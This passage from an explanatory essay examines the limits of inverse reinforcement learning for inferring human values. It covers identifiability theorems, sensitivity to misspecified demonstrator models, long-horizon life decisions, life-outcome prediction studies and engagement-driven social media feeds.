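If a program considers only the first two explanations and starts with them equally likely, the probability that she hardly cares is 0.99 after six days and 0.53 once she has finished. With all three explanations, it is 0.88 after six days and 0.05 once she has finished. An assistant program that used only the first two and stopped observing her on day six might have deleted the deadline from her calendar.

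Hyperbolic discounting can also be the wrong explanation. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that could explain this only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues would not want the program to act on that conclusion by deleting the draft so that the student could write it again.

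A program can still learn what an irrational person values if it knows how she is irrational. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so her behaviour reveals nothing about how she values them. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a program that knows about her optimism can learn which reward she prefers.

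### Whether behaviour can separate values from irrationality

It would be convenient if a program could work out someone's biases and values together, just by finding the simplest explanation of what she does. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't:

1. A person's policy depends on her reward function and her planner, which is whatever procedure, biases included, turns her reward function into a policy. Behaviour can reveal the policy but nothing more.
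2. For every reward function, there is a planner that would produce the same policy.
3. Some absurd combinations of planner and reward function are about as simple as any combination that fits the policy.
4. For every sensible combination, there is one with the opposite reward function that fits equally well and is about as simple.
5. Sensible combinations are more complex than the absurd ones.
6. So a preference for simplicity won't pick out a sensible combination.

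Premise 1 favours the program by allowing that it might know exactly what the demonstrator would do in every situation. Premise 2 is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Without some assumption about planners, whatever a machine does for her, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. Watching the commuter's neighbour at a new junction helped only because the program already had a model of how he planned.

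For premise 3, Mindermann and Armstrong describe three absurd combinations:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her policy anyway.
- She gets 1 point for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses 1 point for whatever she actually does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

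The complexity of a combination of planner and reward function is measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some combinations that fit the demonstrator's behavior need only a description of her policy and a few extra lines of code. No combination that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy.

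Premise 4 takes even less code. Two minus signs turn the explanation that the commuter dislikes motorways and plans well into the opposite explanation, that she loves motorways and plans as badly as possible.

Both premises depend on the programming language. Only someone who already knew the right answer could design a language that expressed it in a single character.

Premise 5 is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for it by pointing out that a sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation also needs a standard of rationality, which people disagree about. When psychologists asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, they got different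 answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is decent evidence for premise 5, but even if the premise is false, premise 4 still leaves a tie between what the demonstrator wants and its exact opposite, so the conclusion holds either way.

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, and infer that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include views about what counts as reasonable behaviour.

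One modest assumption is that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the motorway lover who plans as badly as possible and the third absurd combination, but not the second, in which she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. We could exclude the second by assuming that people mostly mean what they say, and so counting it as evidence when the smoker says she wishes she could stop. Her words are also behaviour, so they wouldn't help without that assumption. Similarly, the chocolate experiment is evidence of a bias only if we assume that a social security number has nothing to do with what chocolate is worth to someone.

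The theorem therefore shows that a program needs some assumption of this kind, but not that it needs a controversial one. In narrow tasks, the assumptions are so obvious that hardly anyone notices making them. For example, we assume that a taxi driver with a passenger is trying to reach the passenger's destination. For the smoker, one could assume that people want what they repeatedly choose, or what they endorse when calm. Both assumptions sound modest, but they imply opposite conclusions about whether she wants to smoke. Someone who builds a machine to learn broad values has to choose between assumptions like these, and can't do so by collecting more data about smokers.

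### Small errors in the model

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the learned reward can be when the model of the demonstrator is good but imperfect. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 if the rewards are almost unrelated.

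They prove that if the program has the person's discount factor even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This applies to all three of the usual demonstrator models, and also when the program is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

For example, suppose a woman can take a job now or train first. She gets 5 points for starting the training and nothing else differs, so she trains. Her discount factor is 0.96, but the program inferring her reward assumes 0.95. It could learn a reward with two extra terms, a bonus of 950 for starting the training and a penalty of 1,000 for finishing it one step later. At 0.95 these terms cancel exactly, so the learned reward fits her behaviour. At her real discount factor of 0.96 they add up to 950 − 960 = −10, so the learned reward makes training 5 points worse than taking the job.

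The two extra terms are around 200 times larger than anything she cares about. If the program had assumed 0.959, the terms would have had to be ten times larger still to do the same damage. A program that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to learn either version. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition is based on the worst case, so a single counterexample is enough. They suggest limiting the possible rewards to likely ones, but that works only if the person's real reward is among them.

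They also prove that no demonstrator model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee that a small error about behaviour leads to a small error about reward. For example, someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee acts almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers coffee to tea, even though their preferences are opposite. Ignoring people with weak preferences doesn't solve this, because a reward can contain huge bonuses and penalties that cancel out and have almost no effect on behaviour.

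*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it also begins with a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, a program can infer a badly wrong reward even if its model of the demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's actual behaviour. But the proof uses an invented demonstrator who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

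Their main theorem gives a guarantee for more ordinary demonstrators:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred reward weights θ̃ and the true weights θ*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the program's model π̃ is from the person's real behaviour π*, averaged over the situations that person encounters. If this divergence halves, the upper limit on the squared error in the weights also halves. The constant c depends on how sharply the probability of an action responds to the weights, so the guarantee is weak for a preference that barely affects what someone does. For biases such as short-sightedness, the guarantee also weakens as plans get longer.

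The theorem requires that only one set of weights fits the data best. It also requires log-concavity, which roughly means that as an outcome becomes more valuable, once the demonstrator becomes less likely to take an action, they never become more likely to take it again. For example, if you prefer chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make you switch. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails, even though it seems a natural condition.

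The guarantee held up well in Hong and colleagues' experiments. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who misjudged the controls or were still learning. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the program's model of the players from near-optimal play towards how these players really played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

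The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different problems. Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that makes the 950-point bonus possible, and they average over data sets. Skalse and Abate include that ambiguity and want a guarantee for every reward. They also measure error differently from Hong and colleagues. The tea drinker and the coffee drinker have nearly the same weights, so Hong and colleagues would count confusing them as a tiny error, but Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible.

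Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems several rewards tie for the best fit to the data, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on their guarantee when its conditions failed could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

In each of their experiments, the program had to learn only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. This is a fair test of narrow tasks, where engineers often know nearly everything about the reward already. It is much weaker evidence about broad values, because engineers can rule out fewer rewards in advance, which leaves more room for the errors that Skalse and Abate describe.

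### Learning the biases from data

Engineers could train a program to learn a model of the demonstrator instead of choosing one themselves. Shah and colleagues tried this with twelve simulated demonstrators in grid worlds. Six were an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise.

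They tested two ways of getting around Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. In one, they gave the program 7,000 policies and the rewards behind them. The program learned from these how the demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. In the other, they gave it no rewards, and it started from the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal and adjusted from there. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards. The naive discounter is a hyperbolic discounter who, like Alice, doesn't foresee future temptation.

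| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Average of all 12 | Optimal | Boltzmann | Naive discounter with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67% | 87% | 9% | 53% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 80% | 74% | 91% | 77% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% | 76% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
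| Assumed near-optimal, with exact planning | 72% | 98% | 9% | 48% |

On average, learning a model of the demonstrator worked better than assuming the wrong one. But when the program had neither known rewards nor a starting assumption about the demonstrator, it learned almost nothing useful, as one would expect from the theorem.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall, because a program that learns how someone plans has to use a neural network that only approximates planning. With an optimal demonstrator, the approximation did more than ten percentage points worse than exact planning. Their results are a little more encouraging than that suggests, because the approximation did better on average. Exact planning did better with every demonstrator without noise, but very badly with some of the noisy ones. Real people are noisy, and neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019,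 so the approximation seems a less lasting obstacle than the assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that a person plans in the same way across all the tasks. Shah and colleagues call this strong, since people probably have different biases in different areas of life. A person's mistakes at chess, for example, may reveal little about her mistakes in relationships. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the demonstrator model from data, and to handle biased behaviour it needs examples that people produced in the same way as the demonstrations it will interpret. Engineers can get such examples for a game by telling people what to aim for. Examples for marriage or a choice of career are much harder to get, because nobody can say with certainty what the right answer was.

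More recent work uses specific biases from psychology. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who can't attend to everything. For example, a driver from southern California may ignore ice that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota would look out for. In a small simulated world, Banerjee and colleagues tried to explain an ice-ignoring driver with ordinary IRL. They gave the program the true reward and let it add rewards for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and patience. The best policy it found was still noisier than the driver's, largely avoided an ice patch that the driver often crossed, and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

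They then simulated 215 drivers with different biases in ten scenes recorded from real traffic. From 80 short drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving, their method reliably recovered how strongly three factors, such as another car's direction of travel, influenced what each driver paid attention to. The result is promising because the method needed little data and standard IRL can't represent these biases. But the drivers were simulated, and the researchers chose the three factors in advance.

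The method also infers the bias from a given reward, whereas ordinary IRL assumes the bias and infers the reward. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring both as a next step. It is easy to add the assumption that drivers don't want to crash, but someone would still have to decide which of the smoker's choices count as mistakes.

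## Long plans and rare life decisions

Most people marry once or twice, and few emigrate more than once. Such decisions involve much more of what people care about than the commuter's choice of road does, so a program that learns broad values would need to understand them. But each one is much harder to interpret.

### One choice and no list of alternatives

Maria leaves Porto for Toronto at 29. It took three mornings of observations for the program to infer with fairly high confidence that the commuter disliked motorways. Maria won't repeat her move to provide more data, so the program has only one observation of her decision, equivalent to one morning of the commuter's driving.

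The program also has no data on what Maria turned down. The commuter had only one other road to choose. Maria may have had job offers in three cities, or Toronto may have been the only place that would give her a visa. Her sister, who stayed in Porto, may love it there or may have applied for the same visa without success. Nobody recorded any of this, and the options differ for every emigrant.

The delay between a decision and its benefits is another difficulty. Maria may have moved so that the children she hopes to have can go to better schools, a benefit at least ten years away. A program that counted consequences only two years ahead would have to attribute her move to the winters and the rented flat.

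### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem of delay with someone who spends 99 days doing a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99% of days. A perfect model of her goal and her plan would be right every day, but a realistic model with the right goal might be wrong on 2% of days, perhaps because she sometimes falls ill. Its accuracy would then be 98%, lower than that of the model that is completely wrong about what she wants.

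Most IRL methods compare probabilities instead of counting correct predictions, though, so a confident mistake counts heavily against a model. Suppose the first model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, and the second gives 0.98 to whatever she actually does. If the two start out equally likely, the first is ahead by 2.7 to 1 after 99 days. On day 100, the first model gives her action a probability of only 0.01, and the odds become 36 to 1 in favour of the second, which has the right goal.

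So the example is less of a problem for IRL than it first appears, provided someone records day 100. But as the table shows, the longer the plan, the lower the second model's daily error rate must be to beat the first model. The first model always uses the probability that fits best, such as 0.99 for a 100-day plan.

| Length of plan | Accuracy of the model in which she enjoys boring work | Error rate needed to win on correct predictions | Error rate needed to win on probabilities |
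|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 99% | Below 1% | Below 5.4% |
| 1,000 days | 99.9% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.8% |
| 10 years | 99.97% | Below 0.03% | Below 0.25% |

Becoming a surgeon can take ten years, and nobody can predict what a trainee will do each day with an error rate as low as 0.25%. Records of more trainees wouldn't help, because each record would favour the wrong model by about the same margin.

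Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the right goal also helps to predict details. For example, someone studying for an exam does past papers and skips chapters that aren't on the syllabus, while someone who just likes reading doesn't. Steinhardt and Evans find the objection reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguistic theory implies that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time the models that best predicted the next word used only the preceding few words and no tree structure. The tree structure mattered mostly in uncommon sentences, which had little effect on the average score.

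That precedent now looks less discouraging. Modern language models have no built-in grammar either, but they track connections across long passages far better than the older models did. A large enough predictor might similarly learn to represent people's plans. Someone would still have to extract the goal from the network before a machine could pursue it.

The wrong model causes harm when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 40, a model in which she enjoys boring tasks wrongly predicts that she will ignore it, and an assistant using that model might find her more boring tasks.

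### Following people and taking snapshots

To see how someone's actions on day 100 fit into a plan, an observer has to follow that person from the start. Economists use the term "panel data" for records of the same people over time, and "repeated cross-sections" for snapshots of different people at each date. Steinhardt and Evans expect snapshots to be much more common, since hardly anyone consents to exhaustive tracking for years. Some online services follow the same users for a long time, but they miss most of what happens offline.

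Their example is an election campaign. If a candidate's support rises by two points between polls of different people, the polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her while 4% switched away.

The same thing happens with plans. In a snapshot of 10,000 people at random points in the 100-day plan, about 9,900 will be doing boring work and 100 will be enjoying the result. A population in which 9,900 people love boring work and 100 love something else would look identical. Following a few people for 100 days would distinguish the two populations, but a larger snapshot wouldn't. Details such as age and occupation can help separate people with different plans from people at different stages of one plan, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this will always be enough.

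### Career choices in economics

Economists have fitted models of long plans to panel data for decades, using much the same mathematics as IRL. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person chooses among a few options each period to maximise her expected discounted reward. The reward from each option includes a random preference shock. If the shocks follow a particular standard distribution, her choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form.

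*The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Wolpin and Keane, 1995), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1997, is a famous example. It uses 11 years of records on young men from the 1979 cohort of a US national survey. Each year, a man in the model goes to school, works in a white-collar or blue-collar job, joins the military or stays at home. He knows how schooling and experience affect his future wages and plans his whole career accordingly.

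Wolpin and Keane found that a basic model of people investing in their own skills needed extending, but the extended version fitted the data on schooling, work, occupations and wages very well. It also made reasonable forecasts of later work and wages. They had data on at most eleven choices per man, so this kind of method can work even with a long horizon and few choices.

The model is best seen as another narrow one rather than a model of broad values, even though the task it covers lasts for decades. The researchers reduced a young man's life to five options a year and chose which facts about him to include. They also had his wages, which directly measure a large part of the reward from working. Few other things that people care about can be measured so directly. The model can estimate how attractive white-collar work was to him, but it can't represent a motive such as wanting to please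 his father.

### How much people care about the future

These models also depend on an assumption about patience. The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't reveal the discount factor. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed exactly what a researcher has to assume to recover people's rewards. If the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the preference shocks, and the current and future rewards of one reference option, only one set of rewards for the other options fits the data. But if the researcher fixes any of these differently, another set fits equally well. This holds even though Magnac and Thesmar assume that people know the true probabilities of everything that might happen next.

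They also cite a result by the economist Charles Manski that any model of a forward-looking person is equivalent to one in which she cares only about the present. The person who enjoys boring tasks is a special case of this result.

To see how this works, imagine that a woman's choices show she prefers a year of legal training to a job by 5 points. Setting the value of the job to zero, three explanations fit:

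| Discount factor per year | Reward during training | Reward ten years later | Total value of training | Total value if the later reward takes fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −10 | 25.1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | −10 | 43.0 | 5 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 5 | Doesn't matter | 5 | 5 |

Under the first explanation, she would probably still train if a reform delayed the later reward by five years. Under the second, she would probably take the job. Under the third, the reform would make no difference to her because she likes the training itself.

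Researchers usually assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, or a particular formula for the reward. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that these assumptions often have little economic justification. The discount factor matters a lot in long plans because a reward thirty years away keeps 21% of its value at 0.95 but only 4% at 0.90.

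A better approach is to find something that affects people's future but not their present. For example, the expected quality of next year's games affects how useful a console will be, but not how much fun it is today. If good news about next year's games leads people to buy more consoles now, they must care about next year, and the size of the increase is evidence of how much they care.

Economists commonly assumed that one such comparison would determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that it may not, because the equation linking the response to the discount factor can have several solutions. The number of solutions is finite if values close to 1 are excluded. For some problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something for good, there is only one solution.

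The equivalent for having children might be an announcement that university will be free in eighteen years. Couples' responses would show something about how they weigh distant costs, but not that they are equally patient about their health or their marriage. Abbring and Daljord note that estimates of the discount factor vary substantially between kinds of choice.

### How well anyone can predict a life

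A model can describe a population's careers well and still predict little about any one person. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested individual predictions through a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. They used a study that followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9.

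The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or done job training. Competitors saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted the rest.

The organisers scored each entry by R², which is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for perfect predictions. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. These entries were only somewhat better than a simple four-variable model, which beat many of the other entries. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and the same families were hard for everyone to predict.

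The challenge did not test whether programs can learn values, since nobody sets out to be evicted. A program might correctly represent that a mother wants to keep her home and still fail to predict that her landlord will sell it. But the results are a reason not to infer what people wanted from how their lives turned out, because so much else affects the outcome.

Researchers later interviewed 40 families from the same study and concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that many life outcomes should be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* describes two reasons they gave. Some events, such as a parent's death, can't be foreseen from information like the family's income. Algorithms can also learn the wrong pattern when there are too many variables. Including more people in the data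 reduces this problem, but long studies rarely have more than a few thousand participants.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone has. An outcome that is hard to predict from one set of measurements may be easier to predict from another. That seems right, so the Fragile Families results can't establish a permanent limit on prediction.

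Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, had data on far more people and more detailed records of some parts of their lives. Danish registers hold dated records of residents' jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital diagnoses. The researchers arranged each person's records from 2008 to 2015 as a sequence of events, like words in a text, and trained a model called life2vec on the sequences. The model then estimated which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years.

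Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported an accuracy of more than 78%. Accuracy can be misleading here, because so few people of that age die within four years that someone who always predicted survival would nearly always be right. Savcisens and colleagues therefore used a corrected correlation score, which gives 0 for always predicting survival and 1 for perfect predictions. Life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the other methods they tried. It also weakly predicted people's answers to ten questions about how extraverted they were, though on one question it did no better than chance.

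The press exaggerated this result. Communications of the ACM reports that Sune Lehmann, who led the work, spent a holiday correcting misconceptions after a newspaper credited the model with "eerily exact accuracy". The study covers only eight years in one country and leaves out people without regular income records.

Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with the Fragile Families Challenge, but the two studies predicted different outcomes as well as using different data. Death often follows a recorded illness, whereas an eviction may follow an argument that nobody wrote down. Still, life2vec's predictions kept improving as the researchers added more kinds of records, which is evidence that better data can make life outcomes easier to predict.

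### What a choice was for

A program can get better at predicting people's decisions without getting closer to their values. Life2vec was also about 73% accurate, on one measure, at predicting who would leave Denmark. A similar model might have predicted Maria's move to Toronto without any information about whether she went for a job, for a man she had met or to get away from her mother. Her reason matters to an assistant because it affects what the assistant should advise if the job falls through.

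In the mortality test, being a manager made life2vec more likely to predict survival, but that doesn't mean people become managers in order to live longer. The model predicts from correlations, so it doesn't need to separate people's aims from the side effects of their choices.

A model can predict what people would do in new situations without getting their aims right. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment were certain to work, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behavior correctly in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but it could still be wrong about what he values.

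We can know what people value without predicting what they will do. Someone can be quite sure that a friend wants children and have no idea whether she will have any.

### Choices that change the chooser

Some decisions change what a person wants, so finding out what she wanted when she made the decision is not the only difficulty. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. After he had a child, he did become boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy.

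In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one, so she can't work out beforehand how much she will value it. Becoming a parent may also change her preferences, and it isn't clear whether she should choose by the ones she has now or the ones she will have later.

Critics answer the first point by saying that people make decisions under uncertainty all the time. Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask parents who resemble her how it went, and use their answers to estimate how it would go for her. This seems a good reply, at least if enough parents resemble her, but it doesn't settle which preferences should count.

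Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving some weight to each. Say she rates a life without children at 6 and parenthood at 4, but knows that as a parent she would rate parenthood at 9. If her later preferences get a weight of w, parenthood is worth:

4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

This is more than 6 if w is above 0.4. If she has a child, a program given her ratings could infer only that w is probably above 0.4. Without the ratings, it couldn't determine whether she gave weight to her future preferences or had wanted a child all along. Standard IRL can't represent the first possibility, because it assumes the same reward function applies before and after the choice.

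An assistant that advises her also has to use some value of w. At w = 0, it would never recommend a change she doesn't already want, and it would have advised the man against having his child. At w = 1, it would recommend anything that left her pleased with the result, including becoming someone very easily pleased. Her past behaviour can show what weight she has used, but not what she ought to use.

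Agnes Callard instead replies in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values gradually and on purpose. Someone who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music already has some grasp of her goal. Callard's account makes many changes in values less mysterious, and gradual change gives a program more than one choice to observe. The account helps less with having a child, which happens on a particular day whether or not the parent feels ready.

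### Pooling people's choices and asking them

Combining data from many people can make up for having so few choices per person, and it works well if they all want the same things. Suppose that 73% of 10,000 people marry when they have the chance. They might all have the same mild preference for marriage, worth 5 points with β at 0.2, and the 27% who didn't marry chose differently through random error. Another possibility is that 73% strongly want to marry and 27% strongly don't. Data with only one choice per person fit both explanations equally well.

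When someone makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, a program can check whether their choices vary, as it could with the commuter. Wolpin and Keane had several years of choices from each man, which helps separate lasting differences between people from temporary ones. Marriage provides far fewer repeated choices. An assistant that wrongly adopted the first explanation would recommend marriage to everyone, including the 2,700 people who don't want it.

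Pooling data from many people is more useful for predicting the results of a choice. Records of thousands of emigrants can show how often they find work or move back, and Maria can use that information whatever her values are.

Asking a person what she cares about is usually easier than inferring it from her behavior. The person on day 40 of her boring task could explain in one sentence what it is for. Her answer would do more to distinguish between the two models than 40 days of watching her, as long as the program has good reason to assume that she is honest and knows her own reasons.

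A Dutch competition gives some idea of how informative such answers are. The task, described in the LISS Data Archive's *Predicting Fertility (PreFer) data challenge*, was to predict which people aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have a child in the next three years. Sivak and Stulp, in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, describe the conditions as close to the best currently possible, with records on the full population and a survey that asked people about their intentions. In a pilot, intentions were the most useful information in the survey, but the best models identified only about half of those who had a child.

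This is a modest result for prediction, but the answers may still have been good evidence of what people wanted. Some couples try for years without success, and others have a child they didn't plan. For learning values, people's stated intentions may be better evidence than whether they had a child.

People can also be wrong about what they want, particularly when a decision is new to them. Steinhardt and Evans discuss relying on choices people make after reflection, such as when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. They think this is still hard to turn into a practical and safe algorithm. The approach also suits some decisions better than others. Maria could spend a winter in Toronto before she gives up her flat in Porto, but nobody can try out having a child. She could ask parents whether they are glad they had children, but their answers would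 reflect the preferences they have now, and she would still have to decide how much weight to give those preferences.

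## Text and behaviour logs as a source of demonstrations

Maria's move to Toronto gives a program only one observation, but libraries hold thousands of books about emigrants, and many explain why someone left. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped found IRL research, thinks such material is so plentiful that a lack of data need not be the obstacle to learning human values.

In *AI*, a set of talk slides, Russell pointed to "vast amounts of evidence" about how people behave and their attitudes to that behaviour. The attitudes matter because a recording of a burglar would not show that people disapprove of burglary, whereas a newspaper report usually would. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell suggested that a machine could form general expectations about human preferences by reading novels and other books, then refine them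 for each person it meets. For example, it might learn that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump and have to reconcile the two.

This would help with the shortage of demonstrations, since a program that already expects people to dislike pain doesn't have to learn it from each person. Russell also calls people "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", so machines would have to infer what people want from records in which they often fail to get it, rather than copy whatever behaviour they read about.

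### What a record has to contain

To interpret a choice, an IRL program needs information about the person's state, what she did, what else she could have done, and what she knew at the time. For the commuter, GPS supplied the state and the action, and a map showed the other roads. She had also driven those roads often enough to know how long they took.

The inference can go wrong if any of these is missing, as it did with the woman who bought fast food because she didn't know she could reach the bakery.

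Steinhardt and Evans agree that the existing records are enormous, with trillions of data points in Facebook's logs alone. But they object that IRL needs curated data, and most of these records aren't lists of states and actions.

| Source | State | Action | Alternatives | What the person knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | As much as the story needs | Described in words | Often discussed | Often stated, but the author made it up |
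| News report | A short summary | Described, if it was unusual enough to report | Seldom mentioned | Sometimes, from interviews or a trial |
| Video | Whatever the camera shows | Visible but unlabelled | Mostly missing | Missing |
| Click log | Exactly what was on the screen | Exact | Everything else on the screen, but nothing offline | Mostly missing |

Their example for video is a film of two pilots flying a plane. The film cuts from one moment to another, and an action may be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls. Recognising such actions was hard when they wrote, but it is much easier now that general-purpose models can estimate from video how much of a task a robot has finished.

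Better recognition doesn't solve every problem with video, though. Suppose someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of his values is debatable, and depends on mental processes that no camera records. If engineers use a ready-made program to label the actions, they adopt the answer built into it, perhaps without realizing it.

Click logs provide the best record of states and actions, and Steinhardt and Evans consider them more promising. But many people hardly use computers, and clicks reveal little about preferences for physical activities. A log may also show that a student read her course notes every evening but not that she was studying for an exam.

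### When people click on things they don't want

A program can draw the wrong conclusion about what someone wants from a log that records every click correctly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without thinking. The host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

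Their model divides a social media user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what she really wants. While she is still interested, each item is worth v̄ to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each item, her reflective self is still interested with probability q. The item also has a probability p, which they call moreishness, of making her continue to the next one whatever her reflective self wants.

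She views 1/(1 − q) items on average before she has had enough. Her impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. This gives:

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, her reflective self stays off the platform. The table shows five feeds, with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

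| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The very moreish feed and the one that stays interesting for longer both keep her for 19 items, but the second is worth 19 times as much to her. A company that observes only the length of her visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, her visits will get longer until she suddenly quits.

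Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only the moreishness of its feed, the feed that keeps a user longest has zero net value to her. If the more moreish items are also more valuable to her on reflection, some moreishness can be good for her, but the feed that keeps her longest still has zero net value.

The company in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it treats what they do as what they want. A standard IRL program would make the same mistake. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, although other kinds might. For example, a user's reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so her decision to quit is good evidence of what she wants. But the model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. That is easy to accept about crisps, but it is the same sort of normative assumption that the smoker's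 case required, and we can't learn it from a log.

### Comparing a Twitter feed with what its readers wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far engagement differs from what people say they want. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the US installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The users then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

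Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when it used the algorithm. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted in general, and a misleading one for politics.

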